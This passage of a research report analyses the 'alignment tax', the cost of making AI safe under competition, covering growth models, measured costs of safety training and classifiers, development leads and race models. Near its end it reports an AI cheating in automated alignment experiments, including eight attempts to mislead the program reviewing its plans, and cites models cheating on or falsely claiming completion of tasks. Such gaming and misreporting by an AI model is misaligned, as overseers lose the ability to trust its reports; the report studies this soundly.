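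These ratings are Wei Dai's own judgements, and a reader complained that he explained them too little. The AI researcher David Krueger disputed the "human safety" row, which rates how much a good outcome depends on the judgement of the people in charge. Wei Dai had rated this dependence high for the pivotal tool, but Krueger thought it was low because he imagined highly competent, careful people using the tool to remove the danger. Wei Dai answered that careful people are less likely to make a mistake, but the plan depends on their judgement just as much. Another commenter wanted to lower the contender's rating from high to medium, since the AI would follow what its owners would want after reflection and not simply what they told it.

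Rohin Shah's disagreement is more about the alignment tax. Wei Dai thought the idea of a quality-of-life improver probably came from Shah, but Shah did not assume that such an AI would need strong global coordination. It might need little protection from competitors if it were as competitive as an unaligned AI. If dangerous AI turned out to be very easy to build, the world would need strong coordination anyway.

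### What makes an aligned system competitive

Christiano's research aimed at something close to the corrigible contender. In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, he observed that a developer can easily avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so the important question is how much the developer has to give up. As in his 2017 talk, he wanted aligned systems to keep up with the best unaligned ones. He wanted alignment to work without extra engineering in each new field, without much more data or computing power, and without ruling out any technique that a competitor might use.

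He allowed the cost of alignment to grow as AI became more powerful, provided it grew more slowly than total spending, so that alignment's share of the budget fell towards zero. Suppose aligning a $100 million system costs $10 million, and that cost rises tenfold whenever total spending rises a hundredfold. Alignment then takes 10% of the first budget but only 1% of a $10 billion one. A method that always took 10% would fail this test.

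One of his reasons was that people can usually tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but not how far an uncompetitive method falls short. A method that forbids some way of training AI, for example, is clearly at a disadvantage, but nobody knows how large that disadvantage will be in ten years. Researchers who allow themselves a moderate disadvantage can easily persuade themselves that their method's disadvantage is moderate enough.

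His other reason was that less cautious competitors would build more efficient systems. He gives the example of an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. Its owners can approve the design without understanding it, or reject it and give up everything that AIs can design but people cannot explain. If a competitor always approves, the cautious owners' restriction leaves their AI able to do less than the competitor's.

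Christiano also wanted alignment methods to last, because if a method needs repair after every advance, developers must choose each time between fixing it and moving on. He knew that this was a lot to ask and might prove impossible. If it did, he wanted researchers to find out exactly why, partly so that society could prepare for the remaining alignment tax.

### Copying what unaligned systems do

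Even a fully competitive aligned AI might not seem good enough, because an unaligned AI could pursue one fixed goal from the start, while people don't yet know what they want in the long run and would like to keep their options open. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) examines the idea that this difference doesn't matter much. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence over the distant future, people with similar resources can do something equivalent and gain about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later.

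The name comes from a proof in game theory about certain games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. In an argument that Christiano took up, Jessica Taylor imagined the humans dividing into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, each should end up with as much, so humanity should keep 99%. Aligned systems would not need to outperform the unaligned one.

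This is most plausible for ordinary ways of getting rich. An aligned AI can run the same kind of business as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different bank account. It's less plausible where success depends on whose values an actor holds. An actor that deals only with others who share its values has more partners if those values are common, so a majority can copy this strategy from a minority but not the reverse. Someone might also manipulate obscure parliamentary rules in a way that favours one set of values and is useless to any other.

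Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail.

| Possible failure | Why people might fall behind | Christiano's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | People can build smart AIs but cannot make them pursue human goals | The most important |
| Value drift over generations | Later generations want different things from their ancestors | Worries much less than about other kinds of drift |
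| Other alignment problems | Institutions pursue aims of their own, such as short-term targets | Real, but a smaller concern than AI |
| Human fragility | An AI can threaten people with a plague or damage the ecosystems they need | People could shelter or, in an extreme case, go into cold storage |
| Persuasion as fragility | An attacker can change what an AI's owner wants | People could isolate themselves, but might refuse to |
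| Asymmetric persuasion | Simple ideologies may be easier to spread than subtle values | More important than fragility, because it matters sooner |
| Value-sensitive bargaining | A minority can threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half | No firm view, but it could be serious |
| Recklessness | Those who don't mind destroying the world can take profitable risks | Probably minor, though he could easily be wrong |
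| Short-term unity | AIs with simple goals may find it easier to form coalitions | Probably manageable |
| Simulations | Much of humanity's influence might come through simulated civilizations | Strange, but no obvious reason for failure |
| Other preferences | People spend resources on things other than long-term influence | Probably minor, but not confident |

Only the first of these is a failure of AI alignment as researchers usually understand it. An aligned AI could match its rivals on every test and still lose influence because its owner is easier to kill or spends resources on enjoying life. Christiano gave a rough estimate for the last failure in his list. If an AI with 1% of the resources spent everything on influencing the future, and humans spent only a tenth of theirs that way, the AI might end up with about 10% of the influence.

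He regarded this as a one-time advantage that would not change the general picture. Wei Dai thought this answer was too glib. If people would decide on reflection that they ought to have cared more about the distant future, even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of what they value.

Wei Dai also doubted that a system could be both corrigible and competitive. He argued that an AI that goes along with its user's mistakes will do worse than one that pursues the user's real interests with superhuman skill, especially if unaligned AIs can exploit those mistakes. Some strategies may also be too complicated for the user to understand, and a user can't copy a strategy they won't approve. Christiano replied that the user would ask the AI to gain resources and keep them under the user's control, rather than give narrow orders such as "start a car company". The AI would draw on everything that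 even smarter AIs knew about which resources were worth having.

Wei Dai suspected Christiano of describing people's wishes narrowly when arguing that the AI was safe, and broadly when arguing that it was competitive. Christiano clarified that he meant what a person would want on reflection, but some participants were still confused about how the AI would work that out. This is a gap in the plan. If the AI has to check each step with its user, it will run much less efficiently, and if it predicts what the user would say after much thought, its safety depends on the accuracy of that prediction.

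Wei Dai thought the word "assumption" was misleading because Christiano's research was an attempt to make the assumption true. If that proved too hard, Dai wrote, it would make more sense to seek an advantage large enough to stop unaligned AI, or to get governments to stop it.

### A one-off loss and slower growth

A small alignment tax can be harmless if it only reduces the resources aligned systems have, but ruinous if it slows their growth. In a hypothetical example, aligned systems start with 90 of the world's 100 units of resources and unaligned systems have the other 10. If the aligned systems lose a tenth of their resources and then grow as fast as their rivals, they start growing from 81 units against 10, and their share stays at 89%.

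Now suppose that they lose nothing at first but grow 10% more slowly, doubling nine times while their rivals double ten times. The rivals gain a factor of two on them over that period, and the aligned share falls to about 82%. In general, if growth is slower by a fraction g, then after the rivals have doubled n times the aligned share is

90 / (90 + 10 × 2^(gn))

| Times the rivals have doubled | One-off loss of 10% | Growth 1% slower | Growth 10% slower |
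|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 89% | 82% |
| 20 | 89% | 89% | 69% |
| 30 | 89% | 88% | 53% |
| 50 | 89% | 86% | 22% |

If the aligned systems grow 10% slower than their rivals, their share falls to 82% after ten doublings, and they lose their majority after about 32. A one-off loss of half their resources would also cut their share to 82%, but the share would then stay there.

Whether 32 doublings are a concern depends on how long they take. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, so ten doublings would take more than two centuries, and people would have plenty of time to find better methods. If AI made resources double every year, ten doublings would take a decade.

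If alignment continually reduces a system's output, it usually also slows the growth of its owner's resources. Suppose an aligned system produces 10% less than an unaligned one with the same resources, and both owners reinvest the same fraction of their output. The resources of the aligned system's owner then grow at a 10% lower rate.

The damage from a delay depends on how fast the rivals are growing. If their resources double every year, a three-month delay reduces the aligned share from 90% to 88%. If their resources double every month, they grow eightfold during the delay, and the aligned share falls to 53%.

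The example leaves out fighting, theft, and the physical limits that would eventually slow everybody down. It also assumes that aligned systems start with most of the resources. If they started with half, a growth tax of any size would put them in the minority immediately.

### Whether the tax has to be close to zero

Wei Dai's "none" and "no" for the corrigible contender are stricter than necessary if aligned systems can survive without matching their rivals exactly. For instance, they might be able to protect themselves even when somewhat weaker. One participant in an online discussion of pivotal acts thought that well-coordinated, well-intentioned actors with 90% of the computing power could plausibly hold off hostile AI with the other 10% by denying it resources, strengthening important infrastructure, and threatening retaliation.

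How much efficiency such defenders could lose to alignment depends on how much harder defence is than attack. With 90% of the resources, they have nine times as much as the attackers. If defence takes as much effort as attack, they could be up to 89% less efficient than the attackers and still hold them off. If it takes five times as much effort, they could be about 44% less efficient, and if it takes nine times as much, they would have to be just as efficient as the attackers.

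Slower growth would also use up this margin. If defence takes five times as much effort as attack, a 10% growth tax would leave the defenders too weak after eight or nine doublings. If defence takes only half as much effort as attack, that would happen after about 42. An easy defence therefore makes a one-off loss much more bearable, but it only delays the point at which a growth tax leaves the defenders too weak. Superior spending also doesn't counter every threat. People need air, food and ecosystems that an unaligned AI might not need, although the AI needs chips and power stations.

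Customers might also prefer aligned systems because they are more reliable. Jensen and colleagues allow for this in their model of AI developers, in which

safety = A × X^α × p^(−θ)

Here X is the computing power used for safety, p is the system's performance, and A and α describe how productive that computing power is. The size of the safety tax depends on θ. If θ is 1, doubling the system's performance halves its safety unless the developer uses more computing power for safety. If θ is zero, better performance doesn't affect safety, and if θ is negative, it makes the system safer.

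They suggest that θ may be low or even negative where buyers consider a product good only if it is safe. Few people would buy a self-driving car that crashed often, however fast it was. But they add that the car maker would face a tax when deciding whether to let the car drive itself in cities as well as on motorways, because the car would be more useful in cities but harder to make safe.

Buyers can reward only safety that they can observe and that benefits them. They notice when an AI misunderstands instructions or deletes their files, so developers have a commercial reason to fix these faults. But a misaligned AI that worked well until it could seize control would look like an excellent product. And if the danger fell on the whole world, each buyer would bear only a tiny part of it and might reasonably choose a cheaper system. Buyers will probably pay for a good deal of reliability, but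 there is little reason to expect them to pay for protection against a takeover.

A cautious majority might not need to outcompete the others. Christiano thought a large coalition would not have to rely on copying, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. Suppose ten developers are equally capable and nine are cautious. None of the nine has a lead over the tenth, but together they have nine times its resources and could refuse to sell it chips or persuade governments to shut it down. Rules that impose the alignment tax on every developer would have a similar effect.

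This works only if the nine can find the tenth in time and agree on what to do. It fails if the tenth can cause a catastrophe with a single system, or credibly threatens to destroy everything unless the others give way. Christiano's points about bargaining and recklessness apply here, since a cautious coalition can't make the same threats or take the same risks. Policing also takes resources from the majority, and each member would gain by leaving the work to the others.

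The majority also has to act before it loses its majority. Christiano suggested that it might take back some of an opponent's advantage, for example by taxing those who save and reinvest the most. In the earlier example, that could hold the aligned share near 90% even if aligned systems were less efficient. But Shah wondered how the aligned share would become that large to begin with. In the scenarios he worried about most, developers fail to solve alignment but deploy unaligned systems anyway, and those systems end up with most of the resources.

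If aligned systems hold most of the resources, they can probably bear a substantial one-off alignment tax, and perhaps a permanent one if they can restrain everyone else. The tax most needs to be close to zero when growth is fast, nobody can enforce rules, and a single unaligned system can do irreparable damage. Christiano's requirement that the cost of alignment keep shrinking as a share of spending fits these conditions well.

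### What present methods cost

Early evidence about the alignment tax on language models came from *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues made the first comprehensive study of the tax from this training. They found that it could make a model worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. Merging models worked best of the remedies they tried, but a slight loss remained. InstructGPT's customers still mostly preferred the aligned model, so a lower score on some tests need not make a product less competitive.

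More recent work has focused on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful requests. They tried one set of examples in which the model gave a short, fixed piece of reasoning and refused, and another, called SafeChain, in which it reasoned at length before responding. They then tested the model on competition mathematics and difficult science questions, and used an automatic judge to count harmful answers to 1,000 new requests.

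| Version of the model | Average accuracy on reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After safety training with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but they left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered reasoning accuracy by only seven percentage points and removed about half the harmful answers. On eight Nvidia H200 chips, the safety training took about ten minutes with the short refusals and 15 with SafeChain. In Leike's terms, the performance tax was far larger than the development tax.

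Results for other models varied widely. A model that DeepSeek had produced from the same starting point lost only one percentage point on a science test with SafeChain, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The SafeChain paper had reported that SafeChain could improve reasoning on some tests. Huang and colleagues found a loss on all three of their tests, but one was a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, so a few answers could change the score noticeably.

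They suspected that the DeepSeek model had lost so little because the SafeChain examples, written by a related DeepSeek model, resembled its own reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this explanation. Researchers rewrote existing safety examples to resemble the normal output of the model they were training. Compared with training on the original examples, this raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for the short refusals and by 21.2% for another set, and the models stayed as safe. The further the examples were from a model's usual output, the more its reasoning suffered. A crude method therefore probably caused much of the loss that Huang and colleagues measured, and a developer could avoid that loss.

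*SAVeR²* (2026) defines this tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, so the tax is zero if the model reasons as well as before or better. The paper's method aims to make the model safer without making it less capable. It first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards the model for results that a program can verify. But the definition compares a model only with the same model before safety training. If the extra training preserved reasoning performance but delayed the release by two months, the tax would still be zero, although a level rival might have moved ahead in the meantime.

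Developers can also add *classifiers*, separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones, without changing the model itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version for Anthropic's Claude models added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals.

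In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a design that uses much less compute. They began with a classifier that reads each answer together with the request that prompted it. This was more effective than the older system but used about 50% more compute. They then added a less compute-intensive classifier that screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the total, to the first classifier. With other improvements, this cut the system's compute by a factor of 5.4. Finally, they added *probes*, simple detectors that read the model's internal activity while it is writing. Probes need almost no extra compute because they use computation the model has already done.

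The finished system used less than a fortieth of the computing power of the classifier they had started from. If the older 23.7% figure is still a fair guide, the overhead is roughly 1%, though the two teams guarded different models. The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic. In over 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, nobody found one method that got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model would give. An overhead this low might be acceptable even to a developer with close rivals, and achieving it took only about a year of engineering.

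The tax for keeping a model's reasoning readable is harder to measure. People can check a reasoning model's work partly because it reasons in ordinary language. As long as the best models all do so, a developer loses little by insisting on it. But suppose a rival found a way for models to reason in a form that nobody could read, and solved the same problems with half the computing power. A developer that kept to ordinary language would then need twice as much computing power as the rival, a tax of 100% by Leike's measure. To measure the tax directly, somebody would have to train two otherwise similar models, one with readable reasoning and one without, and the result would hold only until somebody found a better unreadable method.

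The recent figures for safety training and classifiers measure protection against misuse, meaning whether a model helps with harmful requests. Huang and colleagues discuss one such request, a question about a Spanish swear word. A model could refuse every harmful request and still pursue goals its developers did not intend. Training on human feedback is closer to alignment because it teaches a model to do what people want, but people can reward only what they can judge.

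These overheads could rise or fall as AI becomes more capable. Among the three reasoning models Huang and colleagues tested, those that gained most from reasoning training also gave the most harmful answers, which might mean stronger models need more correction. But three models built from the same starting point are too few to establish a trend, and the classifiers' overhead fell sharply while the models they protected were improving.

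A harder problem is that nobody would know whether a much stronger system was aligned. Researchers can count harmful answers before and after safety training to see what they gained for the lost accuracy, but they can't count how often a highly capable AI would turn against its operators, since it might hide its misalignment, as Kokotajlo warned. If a training method lowered such a system's scores by 2%, its developers could not tell whether they had aligned it with little loss of performance or had lost the 2% without aligning it.

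## When alignment methods must be ready

If the leading project aligns its own AI, people are safe from that AI but not from the systems that others build later, unless those developers also have an alignment method or the leader uses its AI to stop them.

A method can therefore have three deadlines. The *leader's deadline* comes when the leading project first has a dangerous-level system. The *rival's deadline* comes when an incautious rival first has one. The *weak-actor deadline* comes when small companies, poorer states or private groups can build one with a tiny fraction of the leader's resources.

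The capability distribution determines how far apart these dates are. In the original illustration below, the leader needs all its computing power to build the first dangerous system. The computing power needed to build an equally capable system then halves at regular intervals. A rival with one-sixteenth of the leader's computing power must wait four halvings, and a group with about a thousandth must wait ten.

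| Time for the required computing power to halve | Wait for a rival with half the leader's computing power | Wait for a rival with a sixteenth | Wait for a group with a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 8 months | 20 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 2 years | 5 years |
| 12 months | 12 months | 4 years | 10 years |

MIRI's estimate of a halving every two months, described earlier, may be too fast. The table also assumes that everyone learns of each improvement at once and that nobody buys more chips. Secrecy would delay the later dates, and bigger budgets would bring them forward. If someone stole the leader's model, the weak-actor deadline could arrive years earlier.

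When rivals are about equally capable, they all need the alignment method at about the same time. A developer with a two-year lead can align its own system first, then use the rest of the lead to make the method efficient enough for others to use. Alternatively, it can stop the others with a pivotal act, if its usable lead is long enough for both the alignment work and the act.

If the leader does neither and keeps its method secret, the first incautious rival will reach the same level of capability without one. Publishing the method would help if the rival simply did not know how to align its system, but a rival that doubts there is any danger will use the method only if it has to give up very little to do so.

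The weak-actor deadline is harder to meet because so many groups would have to cooperate. If a thousand groups could each build a dangerous system, and each independently had a 99.9% chance of using the method, the chance that all of them used it would be only 37%. By that deadline, somebody has to be able to prevent unaligned systems or defend against them, however good the method is.

### Whether ever weaker actors will catch up

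In his argument for a pivotal act, described earlier, Yudkowsky assumes that weaker and weaker groups will become able to build dangerous AI, even if every large developer holds back. He thinks only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both chips and software would prevent this.

His claim that costs are falling is well supported, and his guess that five more developers would catch up within two years looks reasonable given the table. If the required computing power halves every six months, anyone with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power could catch up in two years. The halving must eventually stop, because any task needs some minimum amount of computation. Nobody knows what that minimum is for a dangerous AI, but it could be low, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts.

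A system that would be dangerous when the leader first builds it may no longer be dangerous years later. *AI for AI safety*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, lists ways AI could strengthen the world's defences. AI systems could prove mathematically that important software is secure, watch for rogue AI, detect attempts to manipulate people, and help develop cheap tests and vaccines against engineered diseases. They could also help governments negotiate agreements and check that others keep them, for example with monitoring devices built into chips.

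If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every six months, a group with a thousandth of the leader's computing power could match the first dangerous system after five years. If better defences also raised the computing power an attacker needed, doubling it every year, the group would have to wait ten years. If they doubled it every six months, the group would never catch up.

Defences will probably improve unevenly, and an attacker needs only one weak point. A software company can repair millions of computers within days, but vaccinating a population or changing the ventilation in its buildings takes much longer. Carlsmith also accepts that AI could damage institutions as well as improve them, especially if the change is fast and disruptive. Yudkowsky's premise is therefore much better supported as a forecast of what weak actors will be able to build than of what they will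 be able to destroy.

### Keeping capability within a safe range

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives a simple model of what each developer has to do. A developer's *capability frontier* is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far. Its *safety range* extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. To avoid losing control, the developer has to keep its frontier inside this range.

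It can raise the top of the range through safety progress, such as better control of what an AI wants or tighter limits on what an AI can do. It can also use restraint, slowing down or stopping before the frontier gets too high. Either way, it must evaluate the risk well enough to know where the frontier and the range are. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces are covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers can find the slime with a weak torch and melt it safely with a lamp, and they must not walk on until they have cleared the way.

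This example of how a lead fits into the model uses invented numbers. The leader's capability starts at 50 and rises by four points a month, while the top of its safety range starts at 60 and rises by two. After five months both are at 70, and the leader must then slow to two points a month to stay safe. A rival two and a half months behind is at 60 at that point. If the rival keeps gaining four points a month, it will catch up five months later, when both developers are at 80.

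If the leader has shared its safety methods and the rival has used them, the rival is still within the safety range at that point. If the leader kept them to itself and the top of the rival's safety range stayed at 50, the rival became dangerous after two and a half months, long before it caught up.

A commenter on *AI for AI safety* complained that the model does not make clear whose frontier and safety range it describes, although humanity's survival depends on everybody's. Carlsmith replied that he had discussed the problem of many developers in the earlier essay, where he wrote that it gets worse as their number grows. The commenter also said that the safety range could mean either what a company could handle if it followed the best current knowledge perfectly, or what it would manage with its actual staff and their usual failures to coordinate. This difference is a serious problem for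 methods that others have to adopt, because a complicated method might raise the range of the team that invented it but do little for a hurried rival that applies it badly.

### A tax that rises and then falls

The alignment tax can change as AI improves. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats it as a function of capability, defined by how much people must spend on safety at each level of a technology, relative to spending on the technology itself. Some game-theoretic models of AI races use a similar moving threshold.

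Some safety problems have a lasting solution. Once builders had fire-resistant materials, they could use them in much larger buildings too. Other problems are ongoing. In computer security, for example, each new kind of system gives attackers new ways in. Many problems are a mixture of the two, requiring a lot of effort until somebody finds the main solution and a little effort indefinitely after that.

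Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak partway through a technology's development. A weak technology needs little safety work. Once a technology is fully mature, nothing important is left to discover about it, so developers only have to apply what they know. In between, they have to do the research as well. He thinks the peak for AI will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. There could also be several peaks, or none if researchers finished the safety work early.

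The height of the tax's peak probably matters most. Developers could easily agree to spend at most 0.1% as much on safety as on capability, but they would need very serious coordination to spend 1,000 times as much. A sudden or long peak is also harder to deal with. So is a tax that stays high after the peak, because competition then has more time to erode people's willingness to spend on safety.

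A leader facing such a peak should avoid using up its lead beforehand. To take an example invented for this report, suppose development would take three four-month stages without any safety work.

| Stage | Safety tax | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 0.4 months |
| Middle | 150% | 6 months |
| Late | 25% | 1 month |

The delays add up to 7.4 months, so a developer with a usable lead of eight months has just enough time. If it pauses for three unnecessary months in the early stage, it will enter the middle stage with less than five months of lead, but that stage alone requires six. If it divides the 7.4 months evenly across the stages, it will have only about two and a half months for the middle stage.

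This is a reason to postpone pauses but not safety research. Developers can do safety research early without losing any of their lead, provided it does not delay other work. They also cannot count on still having a lead later, since a leak or a rival's breakthrough could eliminate it at any time.

Carlsmith also describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety greatly but still cannot overpower humanity. If developers can make only a limited pause, he thinks this may be the best time for it, because they can use the AIs for safety work. Cotton-Barratt's peak probably comes later, when AIs are already superintelligent. Together, their arguments suggest that a leader should use much of its lead just before the peak, on research that will lower the peak.

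Carlsmith is not sure that the sweet spot exists. AIs might become able to overpower people before they are much use for safety, or developers might pass through the sweet spot in a few weeks. He also understands why people distrust a company that advances quickly and promises to stop at the last moment. Pausing earlier might make later pauses easier, because governments and companies would already have practised pausing.

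The peak also affects what the leader should share. In the example, suppose five-sixths of the middle stage's tax comes from research and the rest from applying the results. A rival that received the results would face a tax of 25% in that stage instead of 150%, and a delay of one month instead of six. It might accept the shorter delay even if it would never accept the longer one.

### Whether AI can do the research in time

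If AI systems could do alignment research, a developer might fit years of work into a lead of a few months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, discuss two reasons why alignment research may depend on advanced AI. Researchers need powerful systems to study, since findings about weaker ones may not carry over, and they could use powerful systems to do the research. Supporters of racing infer that slowing AI down would also slow alignment research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but if alignment research depends heavily on advanced AI, much of it cannot begin until shortly before the leader's deadline.

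Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) whether its models could speed up alignment research as much as they speed up the development of their successors. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents did better than human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

A broader experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults in small open-weight models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. For each fault, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on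 one chip, received a score and tried again. It could see the other copies' results but could not use the test questions or train the model on a stronger AI's answers.

The score measured how far a method moved the model from its original result towards a perfect one. If a model got 40% before training and 70% afterwards, the method had closed half the gap and scored 50%. Chen and his colleagues combined three to five tests for each fault so that a method scored zero if it failed to improve the result on even one of them. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

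In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. They also improved results on a test Claude had never been told about, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When Claude optimized for a single test instead of several, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and Claude overtook the best human idea on each one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored Claude, because the humans could not test and improve their ideas, and because Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which made a lucky result more likely. Each copy of Claude cost about $4 an hour, though, compared with $150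 for each human.

In a test closer to what a leading developer would need, Chen and colleagues then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

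If all alignment work were like this, even a lead of a few weeks might be enough. But the two models were only two points apart on Epoch's index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate, so the result provides little evidence about supervising a much more capable system. It also covers only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to correct. The paper was originally titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its new title is more accurate because it limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

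Claude also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often it resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods reported in the paper came from these attempts. The researchers point out that Claude was not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined cheater could do much more damage.

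### What AI labour may not speed up

Automated research works best when a test can quickly show whether a method has succeeded. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that such tests are usually easier to run in capability research. To improve a model's programming, developers can train it, test it and try again. But they cannot give a superhuman AI a chance to seize power just to see whether it would take it, so developers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and judge what they imply.

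Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, think AI researchers could get this judgement badly wrong even without trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards an AI for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Different pieces of evidence may also share a flaw. If three independent tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous system, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If all three depend on the same false assumption, the chance could be close to 10%.

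In other sciences, later work usually exposes such errors. Physicists believed for decades that light waves travelled through a medium, until experiments showed otherwise. With alignment, the mistake might come to light only after a developer has deployed a misaligned system. Current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and others in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed 29% of the time that it had finished.

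Some research also has to happen in sequence. Suppose alignment needs 12 months of work, and AI can make nine of those months go ten times faster but cannot speed up the other three. The work would then take 3.9 months, and even infinitely fast AI could not bring it below three. In Chen's experiment, each copy of Claude made about 30 attempts within two days. If a fault showed up only after an AI had worked on its own for three days, 30 attempts in a row would take three months. Chen and colleagues warn that, for this reason, alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

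Rivals can use AI labour too. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which AIs help to build more capable AIs and another in which they help to make AI safer. If the AIs become good at capability research first, or sabotage only the safety work, the capability loop will run faster. Suppose AI speeds up a rival's capability research tenfold and the leader's alignment research fourfold. A lead that would have lasted 12 months now lasts about five weeks. In that time the leader does less than five months' worth of alignment work at the old pace, compared with the 12 months' worth it would have done without the speedups.

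Carlsmith thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labour now, because it may be the most powerful tool available. He works at Anthropic but writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that he speaks only for himself. In early 2024, MIRI's leaders instead wanted people to stop attempting alignment and first find ways to enhance human intelligence. Their plan would need a pause far longer than any company's current lead.

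### Which methods to work on

If rivals are likely to have similar capabilities, researchers should favour methods that are efficient, simple to apply and ready to share before the leader's deadline. If one project is likely to have a long lead, researchers can work on slower methods that give stronger protection. As another original illustration, suppose each developer has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it uses no alignment method. An efficient method halves that chance, and every developer adopts it. A slow method cuts it by 90%, but only two developers in ten will accept the delay.

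| Method | Risk with ten level developers | Risk with one leader that stops the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 5% |
| Cheap | 22% | 2.5% |
| Slow | 34% | 0.5% |

The faster method is better for the ten equally capable developers because all of them use it. The single leader does better with the slower method if its lead is long enough.

Researchers do not have to commit permanently to one kind of method, since engineers can sometimes make an inefficient method efficient, as happened with Anthropic's classifiers. A slow method discovered early may therefore be efficient enough for others to use by the rival's deadline, but one discovered in the last month of a lead probably won't be.

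Carlsmith warns against aiming only at the worst case. Researchers who insist on provable safety may neglect imperfect methods that would help, and people who plan for a world in which anyone can turn an old iPhone into an unstoppable superintelligence may end up supporting a very coercive world government. But he is also disturbed by how many approaches would fail if alignment turned out to be hard. The measured gaps between today's developers are only months, which favours methods that add little delay for now, but some researchers should keep working on slower ones in case governments secure more time.

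Researchers can also prepare for automation by building better tests. Claude could work on deception because people had already found ways to measure it. An automated researcher has no such measure for faults that are new, rare or visible only in very capable systems. Chen and colleagues suggest training AI to predict which faults the next generation of models will have, and turning a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a realistic test. People can start on this before the leader's deadline, and each good test they finish reduces the slow work left to do during the lead.

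## How the number and closeness of rivals change the safety they choose

The size of a developer's lead limits how much safety work it can do, but how much it chooses to do also depends on its rivals. Economists and political scientists study such choices with game theory. Most of the models below use the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no developer can gain by changing only its own. A dangerous race can be a Nash equilibrium even if every developer would prefer that they all slow down.

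### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and many later models build on it. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

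A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is Δ ahead of the next team. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of at most s − Δ, so that is the most it can expect from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

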